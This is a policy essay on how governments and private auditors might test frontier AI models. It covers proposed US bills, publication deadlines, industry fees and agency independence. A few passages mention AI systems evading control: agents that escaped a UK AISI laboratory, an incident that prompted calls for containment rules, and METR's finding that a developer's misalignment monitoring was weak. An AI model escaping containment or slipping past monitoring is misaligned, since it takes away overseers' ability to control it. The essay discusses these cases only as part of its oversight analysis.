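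Some dangerous abilities aren't on general sale, as Astra's strongest ones weren't at first. Buying access therefore suits repeated checks of released models and their safeguards, but not tests before release.

### Compelled submission

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's review deadlines, and Carson Ezell consider whether an approval system like the FDA's would suit AI. They define approval regulation as government licensing that depends at least partly on experiments the company must carry out.

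Carpenter and Ezell found several ways in which drug-style licensing fits frontier AI badly. The product is harder to define, because a drug is a fixed substance at a fixed dose, whereas a customer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after the developer has finished testing it. The harms are also deeply uncertain, which makes it hard to decide which experiments to require, and the risks may spread from one user or system to others. Several companies may contribute to a finished AI service, so it isn't obvious who should apply for the licence. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that experience with other kinds of AI regulation, and better tests, could help overcome some of these problems.

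Their objections count more against licensing than against compulsory access. The EU's AI Office can already demand access to a model without having approved its release, and a bill in the US Congress would compel access for private reviewers. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill in July 2026 (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

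The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require each of the largest developers to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The verifier would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and a developer that refused could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

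This defines harm but does not yet provide a way to measure it. Nobody has an equivalent of NHTSA's injury curves for converting a hacking score into the probability of a billion-dollar attack, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Officials could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learn to train stronger models with fewer calculations, some dangerous models could fall below the threshold.

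The bill still has no approval requirement for models. The Commerce Secretary could issue temporary orders restricting a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. These orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on those grounds, and Congress would receive every order. This would improve on the unexplained decisions that have reportedly held back several models. The bill would also override the frontier AI laws in California and New York, so its own publication rules would have to replace theirs.

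The FRONTIER Act's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take up the bill in September and, after an incident involving OpenAI, to add rules on containing AI systems. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation judged the bill better than an earlier draft but still in need of major changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

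### A publication deadline, when models change every few months

Another bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the US AI centre into law. It would require the centre to evaluate models from the United States and from foreign adversaries, but not to publish anything. A clause headed "Optional publication" in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) lets the director release an evaluation if he or she thinks it appropriate.

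The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none on 25 June, about two weeks after news of the order to stop publishing. According to the House Science Committee, members added provisions on AI agents, on making models' workings easier to understand and on AI that does AI research. None of the amendments it lists concerned publication. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September but none had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

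The FRONTIER Act came out of a broader draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft's section on the centre lists more than two dozen duties, but they don't include publishing its own model tests. The centre would have to publish only periodic summaries of private auditors' combined findings. The sponsors never introduced the draft as a whole. Transformer reports that its limits on state laws were too broad for most Democrats, so the sponsors tried to pass it in parts.

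The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish its verifier's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The developer would have to describe and justify each redaction, and officials could ask for a review of any that seemed excessive. The public would depend on this copy, because the bill exempts the officials' version from freedom-of-information requests.

A 30-day deadline doesn't require pre-release approval, since the 30 days could start when a model goes on sale. Recent reports suggest that meeting the deadline would be demanding but possible. UK AISI took 25 days to publish its own report on Astra, CAISI took 34 on GLM-5.3, and the two institutes took seven on a much thinner joint report on Kimi K3.

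The harder problem is how long a report stays useful. If a product has a successor after a certain number of days, then

share of that time with a published report = (days until successor − days until report) / days until successor

If a test report takes 30 days, a car model that goes four years without a major redesign has one for 98% of that time, while an AI model with a successor after 60 days has one for only half. Something similar happened to GLM-5.2. CAISI published its report on 17 July, and 28 days later Z.ai released GLM-5.3. The report keeps some value because some customers continue to use the older model, but the buyers who most need a report are often considering the newest product.

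The FRONTIER Act's routine reports could be much slower. Verifiers would have to produce one at least every six months, covering a developer's precautions rather than each release. If a developer released a model just after one report, the public might wait about seven months for the next. Verifiers would have to send officials a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that a new ability or a change to a model had invalidated their earlier findings. But the publication clause covers only the regular reports, so readers could still be relying on a favourable report after the verifier had told officials it was out of date.

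Developers would have to publish their own risk assessments by the time they release each new or substantially changed model. The assessments would keep pace with releases, but system cards already provide much of the same information.

An institute could deal with fast releases by publishing a short set of scores first and a fuller study later, both labeled with the exact model version and test date. It could also list the models it hasn't tested. Car stickers in the United States must show when NHTSA hasn't rated a car, and a similar list for AI would cost very little.

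### Results under the developer's name

Testers can name a model's developer even without a stable product or an approval gate, and both institutes have done so. But the tests must allow fair comparisons. Hacking tests with known solutions come fairly close to NIST's face recognition tests in this respect, if testers give each model the same tools and computing budget. Models are much harder to rank on judgements about whether they would resist human control.

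The AI Security and Innovation Act could make it harder to publish named results. Without a developer's consent, the centre could not release any information that the developer "shared with or provided to" its director. A test score is the centre's own work, and the optional publication clause covers "any evaluation or assessment". But a cautious lawyer might say that the score reveals something about a model the developer provided, and developers would have good reason to argue this. Congress could prevent this dispute by stating that test scores do not count as the developer's information once the model is on sale.

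The confidentiality clause also stops governments from using a developer's information to regulate that developer, so companies have less to lose by cooperating. A voluntary programme needs some such reassurance, but it can protect a company's code and unreleased plans without keeping its test scores secret.

### Industry fees

Drug companies pay for FDA reviews because they need the agency's decision. AI developers don't need a decision from an institute, so they would pay a voluntary fee only out of goodwill or because customers insisted on an independent test.

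The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, nevertheless proposes an opt-in fee. Its *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, describes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, fund them with the fees and assign them to developers. A developer that doesn't choose its auditor can't reward a lenient one with more work. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the developer would hire its own verifier. Officials would write conflict-of-interest rules, but the verifier would still know that the developer could replace it.

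The clearinghouse's weak point is its optional fee. Developers that expect bad results could stay out, as companies with poor face recognition software can stay out of NIST's tests. A compulsory fee would solve this, and the draft Great American AI Act would have allowed one by letting the centre charge large developers and auditors enough to recover its costs. The draft also authorised $100 million a year from Congress.

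The fees would be small for the companies. If five developers split an annual cost of $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million a year. The FRONTIER Act counts a developer as "very large" only if it has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. The fee would be 0.6% of that. Political influence is a bigger concern than cost, but if the law set the fee by formula, AI companies would have less to bargain over than drug companies do with the FDA's fees.

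Tax funding also has limits. The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million a year, twice what the centre now gets from Congress. Jay Obernolte, who supports the bill, withdrew an amendment that would have raised this to $100 million. House rules cap the amount that such bills can authorise, according to Transformer. The committee therefore put off the question, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, said even the larger sum might be too low in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*.

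### Independence from ministers

NHTSA and the FDA both answer to members of the president's cabinet, but their legal duties to publish limit those members' power to block publication. This kind of independence doesn't require a stable product or an agreed measure of harm, so it is one of the easier features for legislators to copy in frontier AI oversight.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would provide only part of it. An administration could not abolish the centre without Congress, at least until the law expired after five years. The director would have the power to publish, which might help them resist an order not to publish. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, and the bill sets no fixed term for the post.

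The bill also allows a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Transformer reports that some members have discussed putting it in the energy, defence or state departments, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth could conflict with testing for danger. Another department might offer better computers or expertise in weapons, but the president would have just as much control over the centre. The discussions would do more to get test results published if they also covered who may block a report.

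Garcia and Siegel Singh think recent Supreme Court decisions, including one about the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, will make it harder for American agencies to stay independent. This is one reason they want private auditors to do the testing, with federal oversight. But their clearinghouse would still be a federal body that decides who may audit, so an administration that wanted to punish an auditor could try to do it through accreditation.

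Another proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would bring outside experts into the government's classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. Mingyan Liu suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The centres could catch errors in the NSA's standards, while federal agencies would still make the final decision. But the centres depend on government contracts, so they would find it harder to challenge political mistakes than technical ones.

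### What a private reviewer can publish

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes to work out which parts of AI oversight should be public. It proposes that governments take part directly in the safety tests that need deep access to a model, because the risks are high, the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to check. Under public oversight, private auditors could examine companies' management and security, and run tests that need only ordinary access. The government of a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for its share of this work, far more than the US centre could hire with $20 million a year.

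*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on private auditors with access to confidential information. It argues that publication alone can't show whether a developer is safe, because much of the evidence is legitimately secret and takes expertise to interpret. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. If the level were published, readers would know how thorough the audit was, which they couldn't learn from a statement that a model had "passed an audit".

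METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, is an example of what a private reviewer can make public. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

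METR was able to name the company when it published these criticisms, and to disclose that some examples left out of the public version had made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But readers couldn't see those examples, so they had to trust METR's judgement of how serious they were. METR can't compel a developer to show it such evidence, and a review of one company's claims doesn't produce a score that readers can compare with a rival's.

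The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers the access that METR lacks. It would also protect them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Few firms would take the job without some protection, but protection this broad removes one reason to be careful. Verifiers would still have a good reason to report what they find. Officials would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

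### The case against a government tester

Critics of government testing worry most about delay. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, reports that Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that checks before release could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wanted any review to take days or weeks. The risk of delay is a good argument against making every release wait for approval, but a weak one against publishing results after a model goes on sale, as NHTSA does with cars.

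Political control is a more serious concern. Carvao notes that China also reviews AI services before release, as part of a system that controls information, and warns that an American safety review could gradually become a licensing system. CAISI has already measured how often a Chinese model repeated the Communist Party's positions. A future administration could use the same method to test whether American models agreed with its own positions, and publish the findings as safety results. Clear limits on what the centre may test would help. Carvao wants Congress to set those limits, impose deadlines and require some public reporting.

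An official result can also reassure people more than it should. AI developers would probably advertise a good government score, as cigarette companies advertised the FTC's tar figures. Frequent model releases add to the risk, since a company could quote a score from an earlier version.

Government laboratories can cause harm themselves, as UK AISI's escaped agents showed, though developers have had similar accidents. A government may also have mixed motives, since an intelligence agency that wants to use a model for hacking has a reason not to tell the public how good the model is at it.

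Leaving the work to private testers would avoid some of these problems, since they can work quickly and publish without a minister's permission. But customers have little reason to pay for tests of weapons risks, and some of those tests require secret knowledge of how weapons work. Governments have the most to add in this area, but also the best reasons to keep the details secret.
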